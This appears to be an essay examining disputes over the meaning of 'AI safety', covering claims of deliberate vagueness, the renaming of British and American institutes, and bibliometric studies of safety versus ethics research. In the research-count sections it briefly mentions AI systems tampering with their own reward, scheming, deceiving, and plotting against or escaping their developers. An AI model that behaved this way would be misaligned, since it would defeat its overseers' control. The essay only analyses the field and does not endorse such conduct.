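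Two wordings of the Safety Conception have different implications for AI welfare. Harding and Kirk-Giannini first give a short version, in which AI safety tries to prevent harms "from AI systems", which suggests that the AI does the harming. Their precise version covers harms from the systems' "development and deployment". If training a model could make it suffer, the suffering would be a harm from its development, and research on preventing it would be AI safety. However, the second of their two purposes is to reduce the harms "caused by AI systems", and research on what people do to AI doesn't contribute to that.

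## Was the vagueness deliberate?

Chau's charge that AI safety became "nebulous on purpose" is true only if somebody wanted the vagueness.

### Chau's argument

Most of Chau's 2024 essay for From the New World is about how effective altruists changed while they fought for SB 1047. Chau borrows the economist Garett Jones's idea of "spaghetti assimilation", in which immigrants take on local customs and the locals take on some of theirs. In Chau's account, effective altruists entered politics with what Chau calls sci-fi logic, about machines that might wipe out humanity, and then adopted arguments that politicians already used, about terrorism, social media and party politics.

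Chau says the AI safety movement first wanted to slow down AI research. When opposition grew, its members presented the bill as a measure against bioterrorism that Anthropic supported, and in Washington they began to talk about national security. Chau claims that people struggle to define AI safety because the movement became vague on purpose, and offers the "fusion" of effective altruism with existing political interests as the definition hardest to dispute.

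Much of this change could have happened without a plan. Chau compares it to politicians courting their own party in a primary and everyone else afterwards, which they do knowingly. But immigrants and locals mostly pick up each other's habits without setting out to do so. If AI safety is a fusion in this sense, it could have become vague because two groups with different worries began using the same words.

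Changing the argument for a bill is also different from changing the definition of AI safety. Someone who switches from talking about superintelligence to talking about bioterrorism is describing a more specific danger, whatever their reasons.

Chau campaigned against the bill. Reason, which published Chau's criticism of it, identifies Chau as executive director of Alliance for the Future. Chau used that title when signing an *Open Letter* that asked for a veto, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the Alliance among the industry groups that opposed the bill. That role doesn't make the charge false, but it gave Chau a reason to prefer the least flattering explanation of the other side's actions.

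### Allies who water down their message

As evidence that insiders hide their views, Chau quotes the 2024 communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky started. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its communications manager wrote that other organisations were building coalitions and trading concessions, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message".

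This is evidence that some people in the movement say less than they believe, and the same document contains more. Several people had advised the manager to be less bold, stay within the range of opinions politicians already take seriously, and build credibility rather than risk it by being weird. MIRI also thinks many people who knew about the danger kept quiet for years or talked about it only with other insiders.

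However, none of this is about what "AI safety" means. A lobbyist who privately wants a worldwide halt might publicly ask only that companies test whether their models help people make biological weapons. That request is precise even though the lobbyist isn't being candid.

MIRI also had an interest in giving this account, because it was explaining why its own approach was better than its allies'. It names nobody. MIRI itself rejected its allies' caution and openly campaigns to shut AI development down, so it is a poor example of a movement that hides what it wants.

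Cautious messaging can still depend on a vague term. A lobbyist who asks for money for "AI safety", knowing that the legislator will think of safer cars, is exploiting the vagueness. To show that this happened, Chau would need evidence that someone chose or kept the term because it was vague. The closest thing to such evidence comes from a witness Chau doesn't mention.

### The search for respectability

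David Krueger, whose 2021 thesis tied "AI safety" to existential risk, belongs to the community that worries about extinction. Krueger says the community adopted the term around 2015 and broadened it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, in order to make its subject respectable. Krueger thinks this partly worked. Krueger was a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, where the other research director identified as an AI safety researcher but not as a researcher in "existential safety".

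Krueger's admission is the best testimony for something like Chau's charge, because it doesn't flatter Krueger's own side. But Krueger was interpreting other people's motives years later, presents the interpretation as a personal view, and cites no letters or minutes in which anyone proposes the plan.

Krueger's main example is the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, gave research reasons for it in an interview that summer (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He pointed to speech recognisers that did well on clear American speech but failed on accents and background noise, and to Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Researchers had already studied such failures, but in separate literatures that rarely referred to one another, and Amodei wanted to bring the work together and set an agenda for current systems. He had read Bostrom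 and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but preferred problems that researchers could test.

Amodei did notice how well people received the paper. Journalists preferred its serious engineers to talk of Terminators, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had spoken out against long-term fears about AI, praised it. Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, since nobody had told them how to work on the problem. The paper therefore won over sceptics by being concrete, even though it supposedly blurred AI safety.

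The other guest, Seth Baum, who heads an institute that studies global catastrophic risk, came closer to describing a strategy. He wanted to find actions that would serve both short-term and long-term concerns, and he called the paper a "clever solution" that could appeal to "seemingly disparate audiences".

Krueger and Amodei could both be right. Amodei may have picked the problems for scientific reasons, while other people promoted the paper because it made their cause look respectable. Amodei would also be unlikely to admit to seeking respectability in a public interview, but he said much the same a year later to a blogger who was looking into the risk from superintelligence. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports that he believed the most valuable AI safety research would also help to solve present problems. Anyone who believes that has an honest reason to put both kinds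 of work under one name.

### Blaming the bias researchers

By early 2024, the term "AI safety" covered far more than preventing car crashes. Google's Gemini model had depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and people were arguing over whether decisions like that were a matter of AI safety. Semafor asked several of those involved to say who had stretched the term.

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who work on bias were broadening every word for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". The only evidence he gave was that most people in the field of AI bias are scornful of extinction risk. But that scorn could just as well lead them to avoid the label. Semafor's Reed Albergotti wrote that, until recently, people who worked on bias and surveillance saw themselves as belonging to entirely separate fields.

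Some organisations did argue for a wide definition, and they gave their reasons openly. Before Britain's 2023 summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, warned that a definition based on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance and direct attention and resources only to challenges that were still speculative. The institute plainly wanted more resources for present harms. That is different from wanting to end work on extreme risks, though the difference may matter little to someone who expects AI to cause extinction.

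Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, was more certain than Yudkowsky that the vagueness was deliberate. He called the confusion of terms "purposeful" and said that it benefited people obsessed with diversity, equity and inclusion, who were good at navigating bureaucracies. Solana was inferring a purpose from a benefit. The same article reports that Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team, which suggests a more ordinary explanation. After a reorganisation like that, people who think about how a model depicts different races may be working in "safety" without having chosen the label.

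Solana and Chau both criticize AI safety as they see it, but each is sure that a different group caused the confusion. Chau's essay even quotes at length from Solana's newsletter, Pirate Wires, to show the influence of effective altruists. Their disagreement may mean that no single group caused the confusion.

### Did Britain narrow it?

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint, denies that anyone had to widen the term. In Nelson's account, academics first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, and the trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work. Their idea of safety was always broad, and the British government tried to narrow it with an institute for technical questions about future advanced systems. The American government kept the broad sense, Nelson said, and included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and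 the surveillance of workers.

Nelson had a stake in this history, since the Blueprint used the word broadly. The tradition is real, but it doesn't show that the phrase "AI safety" always had a broad meaning. In the 2016 interview, Amodei said he disagreed with "the AI safety community", meaning the people who worried about extreme scenarios. Two groups with separate histories may simply have come to use the same phrase once ChatGPT brought widespread attention to AI.

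The charge against Britain is easier to check. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and suggested defining it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". It counted accidents as well as deliberate harm, and included psychological and economic damage as well as physical injury. This definition is about as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's.

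The officials then limited the summit to two dangers, misuse and loss of control, mainly from the most advanced models. They argued that these dangers needed an urgent international conversation, and that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees that the government was precise about the summit's scope.

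Britain deliberately narrowed the summit's agenda while keeping a wide definition of safety. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the summit for the prime minister, later told a UK parliamentary committee that unacceptable bias in an AI was a safety risk. Even the institute that Nelson criticised had a broad official remit. The Independent quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promising that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Nelson could fairly reply that people learn what a term means from how others use it, so a "safety" summit about two dangers leads them to think safety means only those two.

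Safety engineers have a different complaint about who changed the meaning of "safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean taking over engineers' terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and dropping their strict meanings.

Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear power, where engineers defined "safe enough" with a number. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. AI has no agreed limit, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this lets developers present systems as safe for military use when traditional standards would rule them out. They show that developers stand to gain from loose language, but they leave open whether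 anyone meant to weaken the engineers' principles, writing that it may have happened "purposely or inadvertently".

### Insiders who wanted clearer words

Many members of the movement were unhappy with the term "AI safety", which suggests that they didn't want a vague one. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause, told Semafor that people should name the concern they have: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Yudkowsky likewise wanted separate names for separate projects.

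A member of the effective altruism movement proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum splitting up the term "safety". The argument draws on Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who thought that abstract symbols could disguise disagreement. People who rally behind "democracy" each imagine the version they want, and discover their disagreement only after their coalition has power. Similarly, someone who supports AI safety to prevent extinction could end up defending limits on what chatbots may say, or regulations that large AI companies wrote for their own benefit.

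Lippmann's process can happen without anyone planning it, although a schemer could take advantage of it. The forum member feared that effective altruists were being exploited, which is nearly the reverse of Chau's charge.

Researchers worried about extinction also tried replacing the term. Some used "alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent AI from pursuing the wrong goals and killing everyone. Others preferred "existential safety", which Krueger says people popularised to fight the same dilution of "AI safety" that had seemed useful a few years before. If so, the community widened the term on purpose and later regretted it.

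The meaning of "alignment" also drifted. In 2021 Krueger considered it more specific to existential risk than "AI safety" was. More recently, a researcher assured Krueger that they worked only on alignment and not on the crazy safety stuff. Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Nobody seems to have planned this reversal, which makes it more plausible that "AI safety" could have changed its meaning through ordinary concept creep.

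### New names for institutes and summits

Governments have left better records of their reasons. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

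Kyle insisted in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start". Neither statement fits well with Sunak's promise that the institute would study bias, but both could be accurate if it had done little such work. In that case, Kyle mostly changed how the government described the institute. Outsiders took the change seriously. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying he was "deeply concerned".

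Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also warned that future risks might come "from the models themselves", and said that Britain must not ignore them.

That warning doesn't fit the new name well. Under Lin and colleagues' distinction, an AI that escapes control because its developers gave it the wrong goals is a safety failure rather than a security failure, so Kyle dropped the word "safety" but kept one of the main problems people had used it to describe.

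The official reasons may be incomplete. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language resembled the Trump administration's warnings against excessive caution about AI. Krueger thinks that the administration and parts of the technology industry had tied "safety" to "wokeness", and that this led some people to switch to "security". The sentence about bias and freedom of speech reads like an answer to such criticism, but neither Kyle nor Hogarth gave this as a reason.

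Chinese computer scientists have long translated both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, so readers of Chinese might have missed the British institute's change of name. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) uses the renaming to illustrate the problem and proposes a different word, *anbao*, for security. Until that word is widely used, a Chinese document about AI *anquan* may be about accidents, attacks or both, and that ambiguity is not a political tactic.

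In June 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name without the word "safety". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still evaluate AI for risks to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems.

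According to Semafor, the old institute's mandate had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Lutnick therefore narrowed it, and did so openly. The word "demonstrable" may narrow it further if officials think no one has demonstrated a risk of losing control of AI.

Carvao (2025) called the new name "no accident" and saw it as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less worried and expected the institute's "core mission" to continue (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). They could both be right, since Lutnick could change the centre's public purpose while its staff kept running many of the same tests.

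The name may change again. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would write the centre into law. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year. Congress had appropriated at most half that for 2026. Members of both parties were evidently willing to fund the work without "safety" in the name, though they might have voted the same way if the word had stayed.

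The international summits also dropped the word "safety". After the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government planned to publish a scientific report ahead of "the next AI Safety Summit", but the next meeting, in 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit. France held an AI Action Summit in 2025. India followed with the AI Impact Summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) calls the one after that the Geneva AI Summit.

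Each host named its own event, so the titles are weak evidence of a common plan to play down safety. They also give little indication of what people will discuss. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants all countries, including developing ones, to take part in AI, and closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries, also warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. Many people would call those safety problems, yet Britain's summit, which had "safety" in its title, left most of them to other forums.

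### Which changes people intended

Intent is clearest where people announced their decisions. British officials limited the 2023 summit to two dangers, Kyle left bias out of the institute's focus, and Lutnick dropped "safety" and concentrated on national security. The Ada Lovelace Institute meant to keep the definition wide. Most of these decisions narrowed the scope of the work, and they were made by governments, not by effective altruists acting in secret.

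Chau's argument is strongest on the choice of the term "AI safety" around 2015. Krueger's testimony makes it likely that some people who feared extinction liked the term partly because it also covered ordinary accidents and sounded respectable. But someone can want a broad term without wanting a vague one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, for example, is very broad but also among the most exact.

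People who benefit from a vague term would be expected to resist clearer ones, but members of this movement coined "existential safety" and asked for separate names. Chau might answer that researchers did this while lobbyists kept the term vague. MIRI's complaint about its allies is consistent with that, but only the lobbyists' own words could show it.

The rapid widening of the term "AI safety" after 2022 can be explained without anyone having intended it. ChatGPT brought legislators, companies and researchers who had previously worked apart into the same debate, and many of them called their own concerns "safety". Yudkowsky and Solana may be right that some people enjoyed the confusion, but the term would probably have spread in much the same way if nobody had.

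## What counting research papers shows

It is hard to check what people intended by "AI safety", but anyone can count the papers they publish. A researcher first chooses sources, such as the proceedings of certain conferences, and then a rule for which papers belong to the field, often a list of search words. The researcher can then sort the papers by topic, or draw a network linking people who have written together.

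The count depends heavily on the rule for selecting papers. Suppose someone audits a bank's lending software for racial bias and publishes the results. A search for "safe" will miss the paper unless the word appears in it, while a search for "bias" will find it along with many papers on statistical bias, which has nothing to do with race.

### Sorting papers by their vocabulary

Two computer scientists, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, tried to measure how far AI safety and AI ethics have separated. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They read surveys of both fields and listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing".

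Searching by terms alone matched too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety terms matched 91% of the safety papers, but also about two in five of the papers they should have excluded. The ethics terms did worse on both measures. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, screen the 11,831 papers that matched at least one term and keep only those whose main topic was safety or ethics. It kept 6,442. Two people checked a sample of 120 decisions, and each agreed with the model at least 90% of the time.

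Roytburg and Miller sorted these papers using the same word lists. They classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

The share of this collection that counts as "AI safety" depends on which categories are included. Pure safety papers make up 2.8% of the 102,329 papers. Adding the mixed papers raises the share to 3.4%, and adding ethics papers as well raises it to 6.3%. The 6.3% figure best fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, which covers all research that aims to reduce harm from AI. Yudkowsky, who wants separate names for separate projects, would presumably think even 2.8% is too high.

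The term lists classify some papers in surprising ways. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a paper on licensing the most powerful models to prevent a catastrophe could count as pure ethics. "Explainability" is on the safety list, though the loan auditor may well want the bank to explain its refusals. "AI transparency" is also on the safety list, while "transparency" alone is on the ethics list.

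### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. They found that 83.1% of links joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. Their figures imply that about 47% of all links joined two safety authors, 36% joined two ethics authors and 17% crossed between the groups. Of safety authors' links, 73.5% were to other safety authors, and of ethics authors' links, 68.2% were to other ethics authors. Both percentages are lower than 83.1% because links between the groups count in both groups' totals.

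It is unclear how the overall figure of 83.1% accounts for mixed authors. They make up 18% of all authors in the collection but 51% of those in the network, which includes only authors with two or more papers. Yet the overall figure follows exactly from the figures for safety and ethics, which would be very unlikely if mixed authors formed a third group.

Roytburg and Miller can't have left the mixed authors out either. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have co-written a paper, because any term in it would count towards both authors' scores and one of them would no longer be pure. Without mixed authors, then, no links would cross between the groups and homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have put each mixed author in one group, presumably according to which list the author's papers drew on more, but they don't describe this step.

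The paper describes the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field. That can't be right if half of the authors use both vocabularies. A better reading is that people who lean towards one vocabulary mostly write with others who lean the same way.

Part of even this weaker result comes from the method. Co-authors tend to get the same label because the words in their shared papers count toward both of their scores. Sorting these authors by whether their papers used "however" more often than "but" would also tend to put co-authors in the same group, and the network would appear to be divided by that word choice.

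Roytburg and Miller ran two tests against chance, but neither removes this problem. In the first, they kept the network and assigned the labels at random 1,000 times. In the second, they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same. In both tests, the real network was more divided than the randomized versions. With two groups of similar size, random labels would leave only about half of the links inside a group. But the "however" and "but" groups would probably also pass the first test, because random assignment doesn't account for co-authors sharing papers.

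The same study includes a fairer measure. Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which a link means that two papers share an author. They labelled each paper using only its own words, so the links had no effect on the labels. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, again compared with roughly half for random labels. Only 46.5% of the safety papers' links went to other safety papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower homophily to a few authors who publish on both sides, connecting the two literatures. That may be part of the reason, but the way they labelled authors probably also inflated the higher figure. There does seem to be a divide, but it is smaller than the headline number suggests.

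The study's other main claim is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results are about authors rather than papers. Of the shortest co-author chains linking each safety author to each ethics author, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors.

This figure mostly reflects the way prolific authors connect researchers in general, and is not evidence that a few people hold the two fields together. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Less than two percentage points of the original result are therefore related to the division between safety and ethics.

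The evidence that the connection is fragile has a similar weakness. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains passing through the top 1% fell from 58% to zero, but it also fell to zero in the randomised networks. Removing 400 authors raised homophily to 90.7%, which is better evidence that well-connected people do much of the bridging. However, some of that bridging may reflect how much they publish, since someone with thirty papers has more chances to use a word from each list than someone with two.

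Finally, they measured the share of author pairs that a chain of five links or fewer could connect. For a safety author and an ethics author, the share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when labels were random. For two ethics authors, it was 15.0%. Ethics authors were therefore slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from their own, which is odd if the two communities are sharply divided. The reason may be that ethics research is itself scattered among many small groups.

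The co-authorship network makes it fairly safe to say that people in the two fields write together less than they would if the labels made no difference, but it doesn't show why. Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism" and suspect disagreements about risk, evidence and moral priority. But people also write with colleagues from their own department who were trained in the same methods, which could explain some of the gap. Researchers may also read and use work by people they never write with, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

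### A search for "safe", "robust" and "align"

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a different kind of count in *AI Safety for Everyone* to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. The search required a term for AI, such as "machine learning", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also required a term for some stage in a system's life, from design to deletion, but the list of accepted terms included words as common as "model" and "data".

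The search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by following citations from eleven influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, weren't clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383.

They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest was noise and outliers, which covers systems that fail because of mislabelled training examples or corrupted inputs, as when a camera's image is blurred. The others, from more common to less, were:

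- lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody understands
- system misspecification, such as getting the requirements wrong
- lack of control enforcement, including goals that differ from what people want
- unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
- adversarial attacks
- conditions that change over time
- undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward

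The few papers that directly discuss AI as an existential risk fall into the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of older fields such as aviation safety, and that people should see it as a field with room for many motives. They worry that treating existential risk as the whole subject drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general, but they don't want to stop work on existential risk.

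The review found hundreds of papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that cited safety as a motive and dealt with ordinary failures. This is good evidence that AI safety research is not all about extinction.

The ranking of the risks is less reliable, because the search words helped to produce it. Statisticians routinely call a method "robust" if it copes with noisy data, so a search for "robust" is bound to find papers about noise. The requirement that a paper give safety as a motive will have removed some of them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't search for "fair", "bias" or "catastrophe", so a loan audit or a study of AI takeover could get into the first 2,666 papers only if it used one of the three words they searched for.

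The search also ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and included preprints only when they turned up through citations. It left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh admit all of this and call the forums central platforms for certain communities. But these omissions favour their conclusion, because the people most worried about extinction often publish outside journals, and a search of journals understates their share of the field.

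Even a perfect count of papers couldn't show that the field ought to be plural. If economists wrote most of the papers with "depression" in the title, psychiatrists wouldn't have to change what they mean by the word. The practical reasons for a plural field, such as winning over people who doubt the extinction scenarios, would have the same force if the review had found that most papers were about superintelligence.

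### Broad counts and narrow ones

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET, publishes running totals of AI safety research. It needed a definition that staff could apply to thousands of articles, and it admits that "there's no objective definition of AI safety research". It defines the term as research that helps AI systems do what people intend in real conditions, with minimal adverse side effects.

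ETO says this definition is deliberately broad. It covers work on bias, explainability and user training as well as alignment. ETO includes the loan audit because it assumes, unless there is evidence otherwise, that the designers of a credit-scoring system didn't intend it to discriminate illegally. The definition excludes arguments about what fairness is, articles about how AI might eventually destabilise governments, studies that count AI safety papers, and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

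To count AI safety articles, ETO staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety or not, according to ETO's *Documentation*. They then wrote 83 rules for recognising AI safety articles and used them to train a classifier. Most of the rules looked for particular words, phrases or dates. By the staff's judgement, about 73% of the articles the classifier labels as AI safety are about AI safety, and it finds about 80% of all the articles that are.

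Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the same articles, and the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time. Haste or uninformative abstracts may explain some of the disagreement. But if trained people using a written definition disagree this often, a better classifier won't establish exactly where the field's boundary lies.

By this method, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. They made up about 2% of all AI research, and yearly output grew by 312%. The latest figures, on ETO's *AI Safety* page, cover 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations produced 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. Chinese organisations came second with 6,772. The figures leave out articles without an English title or abstract, so they probably understate China's share.

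The American share had been 30% in the previous update. That would be about 13,500 articles, more than the new figure, even though the new period replaces 2018 with a much busier year. The same page reports that American research grew by 66%, so it can't also have shrunk. A likelier reason for the drop, given in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, is that ETO had improved its data on where authors work. Anyone who compared the two updates without knowing this might conclude that America was losing interest in AI safety.

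A broad definition also changes who seems to be in the field. The ten companies with the most articles include IBM and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Narrower definitions give different results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, covers 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, treating fairness and explainability as separate from safety, and put 2,328 under safety.

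*Whose Safety?* used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, because a keyword search can't distinguish "alignment" with human values from the "alignment" of two images. Its safety class covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Ordinary robustness has its own class, and most work on social bias goes under ethics. The paper acknowledges that these definitions make it "partly true by construction" that research on race falls outside safety, so it also checked the words used for racial harm in each abstract.

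| Count | Years | Papers | Share of papers searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, broad definition | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller, pure safety | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety, ethics and mixed | 2020–2025 | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| *Whose Safety?*, safety | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *Whose Safety?*, safety and ethics | 2020–2025 | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

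ETO used the broadest definition of safety in the table but found the smallest share, because it compared its articles with all AI research, including work in medicine and engineering, while the others looked only at selected conferences. The two counts that include ethics differ on which field is larger. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of pure safety and pure ethics papers. *Whose Safety?* found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, partly because it didn't treat robustness and explainability as safety.

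The counts agree much better about growth. In *Whose Safety?*, safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. In the LessWrong post, it rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The choice of definition is unlikely to explain such a large change, though relabelling may explain some of it. Someone who called their work "robustness" in 2019 may have good reasons to call it "safety" now, and a language model that reads only the abstract may count it as safety because of the new word.

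The growth came mostly from outside the older community. In the LessWrong post's collection, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. According to the post, these figures are a lower bound because the search could miss a mention in an appendix, but it estimates that only around a tenth of the affiliations were missed. This counts against the idea that everyone who publishes on AI safety belongs to one small circle, at least at the main conferences.

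A paper's topic doesn't always show why a researcher chose it. Of the 2,182 safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?*, only 28 were about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks, while 761 were about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. One researcher may study interpretability to catch an AI plotting against its developers and another because it is an interesting puzzle, and both could write the same abstract. Critics therefore can't use the count of 28 alone to prove that the field neglects the catastrophes it warns about.

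These collections contain even less about politics. The LessWrong post found only 26 papers on policy and governance among its 2,328.

### Shared problems in separate papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked whether AI safety and AI ethics work on the same problems. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences instead of searching by keyword. Selecting by conference has its own drawback, since a paper on tricking chatbots counts as ethics if an ethics conference accepted it. Safety had no equivalent conferences, so they started from their earlier review and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, for a total of 1,780 papers.

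One of them then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies, from lists covering both fields. Many papers from one field fitted categories from the other. Both fields study unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of where data came from, and malicious use.

Even when ethics and safety researchers study the same topic, their reasons often differ. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations of AI systems so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers tend to want them to prevent failures. Their methods differ too. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do, and only safety researchers were monitoring the written reasoning of language models.

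The language of the two sets of papers has also become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take this as a possible sign that the fields are converging, but note that AI writing tools may instead be making all scientific prose sound the same.

They recommend "critical bridging", working together on shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements. To see how common this is, they had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score each full paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Only 59 papers did any critical bridging. Another 72 coexisted with the other field, acknowledging it but keeping to their own agenda, and 32 tried to discredit it. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack the other field and less likely to bridge or coexist.

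The remaining 95.4% fell under "disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the fields. But a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and most papers in any science leave out most other subjects. Someone who spends ten years making robot arms safer without writing about fairness may despise AI ethics, admire it or never have thought about it, and a reader couldn't tell which from the papers.

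## People, practices and money: how far AI safety overlaps with effective altruism

Critics who call AI safety effective altruism (EA) under another name may mean that the two have the same origin, donors, members or beliefs. Counting research papers can't settle whether they are right, because papers rarely show who their authors' friends are or where those authors first heard about the subject.

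Each of those claims needs its own evidence. A statistician may take a grant from Coefficient Giving, which also funds effective altruism, without having heard of Peter Singer's drowning child argument or having any other connection to the movement. A committed effective altruist may do safety research at Google, which pays for the work out of its profits, so no EA donor is involved.

### Which came first

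The fear that machines will escape human control is much older than EA. Wang cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring catastrophic machine dominance closer. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, dates from 2000. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good.

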